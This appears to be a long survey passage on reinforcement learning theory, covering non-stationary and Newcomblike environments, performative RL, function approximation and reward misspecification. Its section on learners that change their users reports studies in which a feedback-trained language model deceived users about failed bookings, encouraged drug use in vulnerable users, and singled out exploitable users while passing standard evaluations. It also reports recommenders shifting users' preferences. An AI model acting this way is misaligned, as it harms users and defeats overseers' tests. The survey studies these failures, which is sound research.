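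Algorithms that come near these limits must be set to forget old data at the right rate. The main guarantee in *Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2020) requires knowing the variation budget, or an upper bound on it, in advance. To handle an unknown budget, the paper adds a second learner on top of the first.

A variation budget is also a poor fit when, for example, one router in a network behaves unpredictably in every episode, because the total change grows in proportion to time even though everything else is stable. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour (2026), in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses*, assume instead that transitions can change arbitrarily at $\Lambda$ steps of each $H$-step episode and stay fixed at the others. Regret against the best fixed policy in hindsight must be exponential in $H$ if transitions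 can change at every step, but otherwise it is exponential only in $\Lambda$. With 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps per episode, getting the average loss per episode below 1 takes about $10^{13}$ episodes if transitions can change at every step, but about 40,000 if they can change at only one, ignoring constants and logarithms.

### Other learners

When two agents learn together, each is part of the other's environment, so neither can know the variation budget in advance. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) cites classic results on fictitious play, where each player repeatedly chooses the best reply to the other's past behaviour. Fictitious play converges in two-player zero-sum games but cycles forever in some other games.

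When play does settle, it reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing alone. The equilibrium can still be poor for both players. Suppose two players each get 2 if both choose $a$, 1 if both choose $b$, and 0 if they differ. Once both have settled on $b$, a player who tries $a$ gets 0, so both learn to stay with $b$ and earn half of what they could.

### When the environment predicts the policy

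Bell and colleagues study a more direct kind of response in Newcomblike decision processes, where the rewards and transition probabilities depend on the agent's policy as well as on its state and action. In their example, a self-driving car chooses careful or aggressive driving at random each day, and other drivers do not know which. The resulting data would probably favour careful driving. But once the car is always careful and other drivers know it, they take advantage, and its journeys take longer than expected from the data.

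The name comes from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in the philosophy of decision-making. In one version, a closed box contains 10 if a predictor expects the agent to leave a second box, which always contains 1. The predictor forms its expectation by sampling an action from the agent's policy. If the agent leaves the second box with probability $p$, the expected rewards are

$$q(\text{leave}) = 10p, \qquad q(\text{take both}) = 10p + 1, \qquad J(p) = 9p + 1$$

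Always leaving the second box is the best policy and earns 10. But at every $p$, taking both boxes appears to earn 1 more. A learner whose estimates keep up with its policy therefore shifts towards taking both, until the closed box is always empty and the learner earns 1. More data cannot help, because the estimates are correct for the policy that produced them. An ordinary policy-gradient method also shifts towards taking both, because it treats the two action values as fixed and so calculates a slope of $-1$ in $p$ when the true slope is $+9$.

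Bell and colleagues prove a general result about learners that come to choose the actions with the highest Q-values, and whose Q-values become correct whenever the policy converges. Such a learner can converge only to a ratifiable policy, meaning one whose actions are all optimal given that the agent follows that policy. If the policy converges, so do the Q-values, and any action that is worse under the limiting policy eventually has a lower Q-value, so the learner stops choosing it. In the box problem, always taking both boxes is the only ratifiable policy. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational choice must be ratifiable, but the theorem concerns only which policies these learners can converge to.

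A ratifiable policy always exists if the environment responds continuously to the policy, but the learner may not reach it. Suppose an agent hides in one of two cities and earns 10 if its pursuer goes to the other one. The pursuer picks a city by sampling from the agent's policy. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, which is also optimal and earns 5 on average. An epsilon-greedy learner whose exploration fades always puts most of its probability on one city, so it cannot converge. In a variant of this game, Bell and colleagues found that a softmax learner, which chooses higher-valued actions more often without always choosing the best, reliably found the right mixture if its randomness decreased slowly enough. They also constructed a problem with three actions where such a learner almost surely never converges.

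Failing to converge can be an advantage. Suppose an epsilon-greedy learner in the box problem uses running averages and mostly leaves the second box. When it explores by taking both, it gets about 11, and these rewards slowly raise its value estimate for taking both above 10. The learner then switches to taking both, gets about 1, and the estimate falls below 10 again. One reward of about 1 offsets about nine rewards of 11, so the learner earns close to 10 on most steps, although its policy never settles. A learner that starts by taking both finds the closed box empty and keeps taking both.

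Evaluating whole policies instead of single actions avoids the problem. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) report in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* that an infra-Bayesian agent (described in a later section) chooses the optimal policy in Newcomb's problem.

### Retraining on the data a policy produces

Engineers often deploy a policy, collect data on how the world responds, and retrain. Performative reinforcement learning studies this cycle. A policy is performatively stable if it is optimal in the environment it brings about, which is essentially the same as ratifiability. In Newcomb's problem, always taking both boxes is performatively stable and earns 1, while the performatively optimal policy, which takes the environment's response into account, earns 10.

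Most algorithms for this problem look only for stable policies. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) gives an algorithm that looks for the optimal one. It tries slightly different policies, measures the total reward of each, and moves in the direction that raises it. In the box problem, this comparison would find the true slope of $+9$. The guarantee requires the environment to respond smoothly and every policy to visit every state often enough. It also requires a bonus for random behaviour that is large compared with the environment's response. A large bonus changes what counts as optimal, and if transitions respond too strongly, no bonus is large enough.

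Smooth responses are a strong assumption for an environment that contains opponents, who may suddenly switch strategies. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, drops this assumption by letting the learner deploy a mixture, drawing one of several policies at random for each episode. The mixture always approaches local stability, at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$. Local stability means that no change of action looks worthwhile when each state is weighted by how often the deployed policies visit it. A policy that visits other states may still be much better, and Mandal constructs an example where the mixture is exactly locally stable but a different policy would always beat it by a fixed amount.

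Ruling out such policies requires a limit $\epsilon_P$ on how much the transitions can vary with the policy. Even then, Mandal's algorithm guarantees only a remaining gap of at most about $\gamma\epsilon_P/(1-\gamma)^3$, and no algorithm that learns from sampled runs can guarantee less than about $\gamma\epsilon_P/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon_P = 0.01$, these bounds are 9 and 0.09, ignoring constants, when the largest possible return is 10. Taking both boxes also passes this stricter stability test perfectly, because the test does not credit an alternative policy with the response it would cause.

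### Learners that change their users

A recommender system can predict clicks more accurately by understanding its users better or by making them more predictable. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, use the term auto-induced distributional shift for changes an algorithm causes in its own inputs. Such changes can be welcome, as when a collision warning prevents the collision it predicted. They are a problem when the system changes its users although the designer only wanted it to predict their behavior better.

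One safeguard is to make the learner short-sighted by setting its discount factor to 0. It should then have no incentive to change its users, because the benefits come later. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game that an agent plays against its own previous action. Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1, so a short-sighted learner should never cooperate except when exploring. A simple policy-gradient learner behaved as intended, but in three of five runs, Q-learning with a discount factor of 0 kept cooperating 80–90% of the time.

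The cause is similar to the one in the box problem. The agent's previous action comes from nearly the same policy as its current one, so it serves much the same role as the predictor's sample. The values of the two actions stay almost equal, and the learner keeps returning to cooperation. This behaviour defeats the safeguard here, although in the box problem it earned more of the reward the designer wanted.

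Short-sighted learners that had passed the test often failed it when Krueger and colleagues added an outer layer of population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and replaces the worst with copies of the best. They failed partly because this selection favours learners that benefit from their own earlier cooperation. The researchers then rotated the learners among copies of the environment, so that each learner's cooperation benefited another learner. This brought cooperation close to its normal level in most settings.

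The rotation did not work well in their simulated news service, where showing an article raises readers' interest in its topic and readers who dislike the top article visit less. Population-based training made predictions more accurate but also changed readers' interests faster and further. The audience typically shrank to a single type of reader within a few hundred steps. The researchers built these reactions into the simulation, so the experiment shows that a change in training can exploit them but does not measure how strong they are in real readers.

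In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran a similar study with language models. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users in four settings: therapy, travel booking, personal advice and politics. The model was almost entirely harmless at first, but within a few rounds it learned to encourage drug use in users who wanted encouragement. It also told users that bookings had succeeded when they had failed out of the user's sight.

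In a later version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and treated the others properly. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language no longer showed any difference from the original model. Mixing in safety data, up to 75% of the total, did little to stop the harmful behaviour but improved the test scores. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations often helped more, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped lying and learned to talk users out of booking instead.

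In these experiments, the model exploited users more than it influenced them. The vulnerable therapy users already wanted bad advice, and a single reply could not change what they valued. The model's words altered what users did and how they then rated it only in the personal-advice setting, which Williams and colleagues call unrealistic. They also tried optimising over conversations of up to ten turns, where lasting influence should matter more, but training was too unstable to produce significantly more harm.

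Later work has extended this concern. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) trains language models to compete for simulated audiences and reports that misaligned behaviour emerges. It leaves open whether real people, who can draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrication, would have the same effect. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives conditions under which preference data skews the learned reward, which then shifts the model's behaviour, and warns that systems trained this way can reinforce their users' misconceptions. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) concedes that a personalised system might gradually move its users towards commercially or politically useful preferences, which it calls preference laundering.

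### Why "optimal" becomes ambiguous

If a system changes what a person wants, someone has to decide whether to judge the result by the person's earlier or later preferences. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* with an MDP whose reward function $R_\theta$ depends on the person's state of mind $\theta$, which the system's actions can change. They call the problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal under every $R_\theta$ that the person could come to have.

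In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates being shown them at $-100$, but seeing them makes him a believer who rates it at $+100$. If doing nothing is worth 0, showing him the theories at every step totals $-100$ after one step, 0 after two and $+100$ after three. A system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them therefore converts him whenever it plans at least three steps ahead, even though the original Bob would have wanted it never to do so.

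Adding Bob's state of mind to the state would make this an ordinary MDP, and Q-learning could converge to the optimal policy, which would be to convert him. The designer has restored stationarity by assuming that Bob's opinion at each moment is the right standard, and the convergence theorem doesn't establish that it is. Nor can we tell from the MDP whether the influence is bad. Its transition probabilities and rewards could be exactly the same if the system offered difficult music lessons that Bob hated at first and later loved.

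A shorter planning horizon does not reliably prevent harmful influence either. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of problems, influence is optimal over a long enough horizon whenever it raises the long-run average rating. But clickbait is rewarded immediately and loses readers' trust later, so a system that plans only one step ahead chooses it, while one that plans further ahead may not.

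They compare eight objectives. Besides Bob, their examples include Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate being one.

| Objective | Whose preferences count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | The system converts Bob |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | It converts Bob even with a one-step horizon |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | It keeps Bob a believer if he starts as one, and makes Derek an unhappy poet |
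| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | It cannot aim for better preferences than those, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, if the system leaves their development unchanged | Often it can do nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, one step ahead | It chooses clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer picks | The designer may pick badly |
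| Unambiguous improvement | All that the person could come to have, each of which must prefer the result to inaction | For Bob, it can only do nothing |

Carroll and colleagues consider standard recommender systems closest to the real-time objective and the usual form of RLHF closest to the final one. They conclude that there may be no fully satisfactory objective, but point out that people help each other acceptably without one.

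### A world too large to solve

Some researchers think that convergence to a fixed optimal policy is the wrong aim. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) develops Javed and Sutton's 2024 hypothesis that the world is bigger than the agent. The agent may therefore lack the capacity to learn the optimal solution and should keep adjusting an approximate one, which researchers call tracking. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) gives a sense of the scale by calculating that an optimal policy for an environment with $n$ states and $m$ actions contains $n \log m$ bits of information about it. With two actions and the roughly $10^{30}$ states that 100 yes-or-no features can produce, that is about $10^{30}$ bits.

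Tracking can help a small agent even when the rules never change. Suppose one action's reward alternates between 1 for 1,000 steps and 0 for 1,000 steps, while the other action always gives 0.5. If the state includes a clock, this is an ordinary MDP whose optimal policy averages 0.75 per step. An agent that can store only one value per action cannot represent that policy, and it averages 0.5 if it settles on either action. If it instead sees the reward each action would have given and updates its values with a constant step size of 0.1, it chooses wrongly for only about seven steps after each change and averages almost 0.75.

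An agent that keeps adapting must avoid losing what it has learned. Rojas and Lee describe this as the stability-plasticity dilemma, the central problem of continual reinforcement learning, where agents learn without end. They build on a definition of plasticity as how much information can flow from an agent's observations into its actions. An agent that overreacts to every random fluctuation can be highly plastic by that measure, so plasticity alone does not show that it is learning anything useful.

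A regret bound against the best fixed policy can hold even if that policy is not optimal and the learner never settles on it or cannot represent it. In the clock example, the tracking agent beats the best fixed action by almost 0.25 per step, which anyone with a record of the rewards can check. Schlisselberg and colleagues prove bounds against fixed policies in environments where some transitions change arbitrarily, so a learner can have performance guarantees without converging.

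But these bounds use the reward that the fixed policy would have earned in the environment the learner actually faced. An agent that always takes both boxes always finds the closed box empty, so taking only the closed box would have earned 0. The agent therefore has no regret, although it earns 1 per step when it could have earned 10.

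## Value functions and policies the learner cannot represent

Like the tracking agent in the clock example, most practical learners may be unable to represent the optimal policy, because their environments are far too large for a table. With 100 yes-or-no features, there are about $10^{30}$ possible states. A learner that had visited a billion states per second since the beginning of the universe would have reached fewer than one in a thousand of them.

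Engineers therefore replace the table with a restricted function class $\mathcal{F}$, such as all the functions that a particular neural network can compute. Theorists often study linear classes, where the learner knows $d$ features $\phi(s,a)$ of each state-action pair and learns $d$ weights $\theta$:

$$f(s,a) = \langle \phi(s,a), \theta \rangle = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i(s,a)\,\theta_i$$

Each weight affects the value estimates of many states, so the learner can estimate the value of a state it has never visited, but an update that corrects one state's estimate can make another's less accurate.

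Two conditions describe how well a class suits an environment. With $\mathcal{B}$ for the Bellman operator, they are

$$\text{realizability: } Q^* \in \mathcal{F}, \qquad \text{Bellman completeness: } \mathcal{B}f \in \mathcal{F} \text{ for every } f \in \mathcal{F}$$

Realizability requires the function class to contain the value function the learner is trying to find. Completeness also requires the class to contain the result of applying a Bellman update to any function in it. A table with a separate entry for every state or state-action pair meets both conditions.

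### A weight that grows without limit

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows by example that realizability alone does not guarantee convergence. The example's environment has two states and one action. The first state leads to the second, the second leads to itself, and every reward is 0. The learner has one weight $w$ and estimates the states' values as $w$ and $2w$. Both true values are 0, so $w = 0$ represents them exactly.

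Let the discount factor be 0.9 and the step size 0.1, and suppose that every update starts from the first state. The target is then $0.9 \times 2w = 1.8w$, and the update is

$$w \leftarrow w + 0.1\,(1.8w - w) = 1.08w$$

The weight grows by 8% per update, from 1 to about 2,200 after 100 updates. Each update raises the first state's value towards the target, but it also raises the second state's value by twice as much, which raises the target. Shrinking the step size does not stop the growth; with a step size of $1/n$, which meets the Robbins–Monro conditions, $w$ still grows roughly as $n^{0.8}$.

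Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto named the combination behind this failure the "deadly triad". It consists of function approximation, bootstrapping (using the learner's own estimates as targets) and off-policy data, which come from a different policy than the one the learner is evaluating, or in different proportions. In the example, removing any one of the three stops the growth:

- With a table, the first state's entry would settle at 0.9 times the second's. That could be wrong, since the learner never updates the second entry, but it would be stable.
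- Without bootstrapping, the target would be the actual return of 0, and $w$ would shrink by 10% per update.
- With on-policy data, nearly all updates would start from the second state, where the target of $1.8w$ is below the current estimate of $2w$. Each of these updates lowers $w$ by 4%.

On average, the weight grows whenever more than a third of the updates start from the first state.

There is a general proof of convergence for the on-policy case when the learner only estimates the value of a fixed policy with a linear class. In the long run, the next state has the same distribution as the current one, so averaging over next states cannot increase the mean squared error, and discounting shrinks it. Replacing the result with the closest function in the class cannot increase the error either. With off-policy data, the next states may be ones the data seldom include, so averaging over them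 can increase the error.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the best-known counterexample, an environment Leemon Baird built in 1995 in which five outer states all lead to one inner state. When a linear Q-learner samples all six states equally often, its weights grow without bound. The survey contrasts this with TD-Gammon, a successful backgammon program from the same period that used bootstrapping and function approximation but learned from its own games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the deep Q-network combines all three elements of the triad, since it also learns from stored experience that earlier versions of its policy produced. It still learned to play Atari games, so the triad can cause divergence but does not always do so.

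### Variants that converge

The deep Q-network computes its targets from a target network, a copy of the network that it refreshes only occasionally. This keeps the targets fixed between refreshes but does not remove the cause of the divergence. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* shows that if the learner fits each fixed target completely before the next refresh, the method becomes a series of regressions. In the two-state example, each regression on data from the first state sets $w$ to 1.8 times its previous value.

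Adding a target network and truncation, which caps the estimates, can make linear Q-learning provably stable, according to *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026). The algorithm then needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ samples to reduce its error to $\epsilon$ plus a term that depends on how well the function class fits.

The learner can also rely less on its own value estimates by adding up the rewards of $n$ steps before using an estimate. *Analysis of Off-Policy n-Step TD-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) proves that estimating a fixed policy's value from off-policy data converges when $n$ is large enough. In the two-state example, the target becomes $0.9^n \times 2w$, which is smaller than $w$ when $n \geq 7$.

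Baird's own remedy was to minimise the squared difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation by ordinary gradient descent. This converges, but possibly to the wrong function. Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, show why. If the data have distribution $\mu$, the average squared difference on sampled transitions is

$$\lVert f - \mathcal{B}f \rVert_\mu^2 + \gamma^2\, \mathbb{E}_\mu\!\left[\mathrm{Var}\!\left(\max_b f(s',b)\right)\right]$$

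The first term is the intended objective. The second penalises any function whose value varies across the possible next states, even if that function is $Q^*$. More data does not remove this penalty, which disappears only when transitions are deterministic. Some other methods that prevent divergence also converge to a biased answer, which may be suboptimal.

### What completeness adds

Fitted Q-iteration, the standard method for a fixed dataset, is a series of regressions. In round $k$, it looks for the function in the class that best predicts the observed reward plus the discounted value of the next state under the previous round's function:

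$$f_k = \arg\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \sum_{(s,a,r,s')} \left(f(s,a) - r - \gamma \max_b f_{k-1}(s',b)\right)^2$$

The correct answer to this regression is $\mathcal{B}f_{k-1}$. Completeness ensures that the class contains this function in every round, so each regression is an ordinary prediction problem with an attainable solution. The class in the two-state example is not complete, because applying the Bellman operator to the values $(w, 2w)$ gives $(1.8w, 1.8w)$, which has the form $(u, 2u)$ only if $w = 0$.

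With completeness and good coverage, Chen and Jiang prove that the number of samples that suffices for a loss of at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the largest possible return is about

$$\frac{C \ln(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^4}$$

Here $C$ is the concentrability coefficient, now taken over all policies, not only an optimal one. The number of states does not appear in the formula, and the guarantee holds even if the functions $f_k$ never converge. If $C$ is 4, the discount factor is 0.9 and the class has a million functions, limiting the loss to 10% with 99% confidence takes about 74 million samples, ignoring constants.

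Enlarging the class can destroy completeness. In the two-state environment, a class that contains only the zero function is complete. Adding the function with values $(1, 2)$ breaks completeness, because the class must then also contain $(1.8, 1.8)$, $(1.62, 1.62)$, and so on indefinitely. Enlarging the class cannot break realizability, because a class that contains $Q^*$ still contains it after any addition. Switching to a larger network therefore makes the class more likely to contain $Q^*$, but may forfeit the guarantee for fitted Q-iteration. Chen and Jiang also analyse an algorithm with a second class $\mathcal{G}$ that only has to contain $\mathcal{B}f$ for each $f$ in $\mathcal{F}$. Enlarging $\mathcal{G}$ cannot break that condition, but the learner then needs more data.

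### When the right answer is in the class but hard to find

Perhaps a better algorithm could do without completeness. Two lower bounds rule this out in general.

Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, assume that $Q^*$ is linear in $d$ features that the learner knows. The learner can also query a simulator in any state, so it doesn't have to find its way anywhere. Even so, any algorithm that reliably finds good actions in problems with $H$ steps needs, in the worst case, a number of queries that is exponential in either $d$ or $H$:

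$$\min\left(e^{\Omega(d)},\ \Omega(2^H)\right)$$

The proof hides one good action among exponentially many others. The actions have nearly perpendicular feature vectors, which is possible because a high-dimensional space has room for exponentially many of them. The weights of $Q^*$ point along the hidden action's vector, so the other actions' values are small. At the last step, they are so small that the randomness in the rewards obscures them. The hidden action's advantage grows by a constant factor with each step back towards the start, where it is at least a quarter of the largest reward. An algorithm must therefore either try exponentially many actions or measure exponentially small rewards. With 5,000 features and 50 steps, the bound is on the order of $10^{15}$ queries, ignoring constants.

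This result requires randomness, although the construction needs it only in the final rewards. Weisz and colleagues cite a 2013 algorithm that, in fully deterministic environments, makes at most $d$ suboptimal choices over any number of episodes. A polynomial number of simulator queries is enough under a stronger form of realizability, in which the features can represent the Q-function of every policy.

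That stronger condition does not help a learner with a fixed dataset. Chen and Jiang had conjectured that realizability and good coverage are not enough in this setting, and Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proved it. In their construction, the learner makes one real decision. A safe action leads to a known reward of about 3/8 per step. A risky action leads to a random "middle" state from a hidden subset, and from there either to a win (a reward of 1 forever) or to a loss (0 forever). No policy can reach the other middle states, but the dataset includes them, and they lead either to a loss or to a bonus state whose reward the data never show. The learner has to tell two kinds of world apart:

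| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of middle states that are reachable | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance of a win from a reachable middle state | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance of the bonus state from an unreachable one | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Wins among sampled transitions from middle states | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Bonus states among them | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Losses among them | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Better action | safe | risky |

The totals are identical, so the learner can distinguish the worlds only if the same middle states recur in the data, which is unlikely until the dataset is large relative to the number of states $S$. Foster and colleagues prove that the learner needs at least about $S^{1/3}$ samples, even though there are only two actions and two candidate Q-functions, one of which is exactly right. For $10^{30}$ states, that is about ten billion samples. A learner that could choose its own actions would only need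 to take the risky action 100 times and see whether it won about 25 times or about 50.

This failure comes from extra data about states that do not matter, which Foster and colleagues call over-coverage, whereas most coverage failures come from missing data. If the data must come from policies that someone actually ran, the problem is milder, but the number of samples must still grow with the number of states, or else exponentially with the coverage coefficient or the effective horizon.

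Making the class complete would not help here either. Applying the Bellman operator to the wrong candidate gives a function that depends on which middle states are reachable. A complete class would therefore need such a function for every possible subset of middle states, so $\ln|\mathcal{F}|$ would grow in proportion to the number of states.

### Efficient algorithms under linear completeness

Completeness is more useful when a small set of features guarantees it. Linear Bellman completeness means that applying the Bellman operator to any linear function of the features gives another linear function of them. It holds for tabular representations and for some standard models in control theory.

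Earlier work had shown that a learner that explores for itself needs only a polynomial number of samples under this condition, but the algorithms had to solve computationally intractable optimisation problems. Exploration is the obstacle because the usual exploration bonuses are quadratic in the features, so the updated values are no longer linear.

Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *Linear Bellman Completeness Suffices for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Few Actions*, constructed bonuses that keep the values linear. With $A$ actions, their algorithm needs at most

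$$\left(\frac{HdA}{\varepsilon}\right)^{O(A)}$$

samples and computing steps. For two or three actions this is polynomial, but the exponent grows with the number of actions, so the algorithm is impractical when there are many. If only $Q^*$ is linear, they note, no efficient algorithm exists at all unless the complexity classes NP and RP are equal, which most computer scientists doubt.

Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo (2026), in *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions*, removed the dependence on the number of actions for environments where only the starting state and the rewards are random. Their algorithm works through the episode one step at a time, finding for each step a small set of policies whose average features can be combined to give those of any other policy. Data from these policies are enough to estimate the values of all the others.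 The algorithm's complexity is polynomial in $d$, $H$ and $1/\varepsilon$, as long as it can find the highest-valued action in a given state. Whether this is also possible with random transitions and many actions remains open.

### Where the agent ends and the environment begins

Whether a function class is realizable or complete can depend on how the analyst describes the problem. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, gives the example of Atari programs that shrink each screen image before passing it to the network. The analyst can treat the shrinking as part of the environment, which makes the small image the state, or as part of the agent, which makes the full image the state. The program does the same thing either way, but $Q^*$ is a different function in each description.

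Suppose two situations are equally likely, the only available action earns a reward of 1 in one and 0 in the other, and the learner's class contains only the function that predicts 0.5 everywhere. If the analyst treats the situations as two states, the true values are 1 and 0, and realizability fails. A standard bound that allows for this error guarantees an average reward of at least $0.5 - 2\sqrt{0.25} = -0.5$, which is useless because rewards are never negative. If the analyst treats them as one state with a random reward, the true value is 0.5, realizability holds and the bound guarantees 0.5. The learner, its data and its actual reward are the same in both cases.

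This also blurs the line between realizability and full observability. The earlier agent that could not tell A from B can equally be described as having an incomplete view of the state or as seeing the state but having a function class that assigns A and B the same values. Jiang concludes that data from normal operation cannot verify these assumptions, and proposes conditions that do not depend on which description is used. For a one-step problem, the main condition requires some function in the class to predict the correct average reward under each policy that the class can produce, but the function need not be right in every state. The function that predicts 0.5 meets this condition under both descriptions.

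### Matching the best policy in the class

Another way to avoid the issue is to compare the learner only with policies it could have chosen. In agnostic reinforcement learning, the learner has a class of policies $\Pi$ that may not include an optimal one, and it must find a policy $\hat\pi$ with

$$J(\hat\pi) \ge \max_{\pi \in \Pi} J(\pi) - \varepsilon$$

In the two-state example with A and B, suppose $\Pi$ contains only "always stay" and "always leave". Starting in A, these policies collect 10 and 0. The agnostic goal is to get close to 10, although an unrestricted agent could collect 18. An agnostic guarantee therefore allows a suboptimal limit, which the designer accepted by choosing the class.

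In supervised learning, a single number, the VC dimension, determines whether a class is learnable in this sense. In the doctoral thesis *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, Li (2025) looks for a counterpart for reinforcement learning. The main candidate is the spanning capacity, which is the largest number of state-action pairs that policies in $\Pi$ can reach at any one step, over all deterministic environments. It is at most 100 for a class of 100 deterministic policies and about a million for the class of all policies with two actions and 20 steps.

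A small spanning capacity is both necessary and sufficient for efficient learning in the worst case if the learner has a simulator that can start anywhere, or one it can reset to states it has visited. Li proves that when the learner can only play episodes from the start, a small spanning capacity is not sufficient on its own, but is sufficient when combined with another condition on the structure of the class.

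The thesis also shows that without a realizable value function, a learner may be unable to benefit from an environment that is easy to cover, meaning one where a single well-chosen data distribution would serve every policy in the class. Value-based methods can exploit this property, but Li constructs such an environment where any agnostic policy learner needs a number of samples exponential in the horizon, even with a simulator. This supports the common view among researchers that policy-learning methods cannot explore.

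Practical policy learners use neural networks with no guarantee that the policy class contains an optimal policy. *Convergence and Sample Complexity of First-Order Methods for Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Sherman, Koren and Mansour, 2025) gives a condition under which they can still succeed, called variational gradient dominance. It requires that whenever a policy is much worse than the best in the class, a small move towards some other policy in the class improves it noticeably. The parameter $\nu$ measures how weak this improvement may be, and $\varepsilon_{\text{vgd}}$ is the loss that remains even when no small move helps. The condition is strictly weaker than the usual combination of coverage and completeness for policy classes.

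For conservative policy iteration, a method from 2002 that mixes each new policy with the old ones, they prove that the loss after $K$ rounds is at most about

$$\frac{\nu^2}{K} + \nu\varepsilon + \varepsilon_{\text{vgd}}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is now the error in fitting each round's values. With $\nu = 10$, the first term falls to 0.1 after about 1,000 rounds, but the method must then keep about 1,000 separate networks in memory. Their alternatives need at most two networks at a time, and the corresponding term shrinks as $\nu^2/K^{2/3}$, which takes about 32,000 rounds to reach 0.1. These alternatives also require the class to be convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its policies.

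Sherman and colleagues measured the condition in several standard environments and found reasonable values of $\nu$. But it can fail even when the class contains every policy, as it does for the earlier policy that stays in A and would return from B. Assuming gradient dominance therefore means assuming that part of the exploration problem is already solved.

### Why training on right and wrong answers reduces variety

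Language models trained with verifiable rewards often give less varied answers, which is why their pass@256 can fall while their accuracy rises. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) attributes part of this loss of variety to misspecification, meaning that the model family does not contain the ideal distribution of answers.

When every answer earns 1 or 0, the expected reward does not distinguish a model that always repeats one correct answer from a model that gives every correct answer in turn. A common remedy is to penalise distance from the base model $a$. If $\mu_q$ is the validity of model $q$, meaning the probability that its answer is correct, training maximises

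$$\mu_q - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, a)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence in the second term measures how far $q$ has moved from $a$. If the learner could represent any distribution, the optimal distribution would approach the filtered model as $\beta$ approached zero. The filtered model samples from the base model and discards wrong answers, so it is always correct and keeps the base model's relative frequencies of the correct answers.

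A real network may be unable to represent the filtered model, in which case the objective determines how imperfect substitutes are ranked. Dymetman gives an example with five possible answers, of which the first three are correct. The base model gives the five answers with probabilities 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, so the filtered model's probabilities are 0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0 and 0. One substitute follows the filtered model 93% of the time and otherwise gives a wrong answer. The other gives the third answer 88% of the time. The distance in the table is total variation, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

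| | Varied substitute | Concentrated substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Distance from the filtered model | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| KL divergence from the base model | 0.44 | 1.22 |
| Objective when $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.886 | 0.858 |
| Objective when $\beta = 0.01$ | 0.926 | 0.968 |

When $\beta$ is below about 0.064, the concentrated substitute scores higher on the objective because its 0.05 advantage in validity outweighs the penalty. Weaker regularisation therefore favours whichever available model is correct most often. For a model that writes one token at a time, the easiest way to be correct almost always is to memorise a few correct answers. Reproducing the filtered model would instead require the right probabilities at every point where correct answers diverge.

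Dymetman tested this on sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, where a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. The trained model conditioned only on the previous token, so its choice of the last token could not depend directly on the first. With $\beta = 0.2$, it put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token. With $\beta = 0.1$, it put 97% on one of the nine correct sequences. At the smallest values of $\beta$, its distance from the filtered model was about 0.67, although a model of the same type could get as close as 0.37.

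The link between small $\beta$ and collapse is a qualitative prediction, not a theorem, and misspecification is not the only cause of collapse. When Dymetman let the model see both earlier tokens, so that it could represent the filtered model exactly, gradient ascent from the base model still collapsed when $\beta$ was small. The same $\beta$ also has different effects on different base models. The ideal solution reaches 90% validity at $\beta = 0.23$ if 10% of the base model's outputs are valid, but at $\beta = 0.45$ if half of them are.

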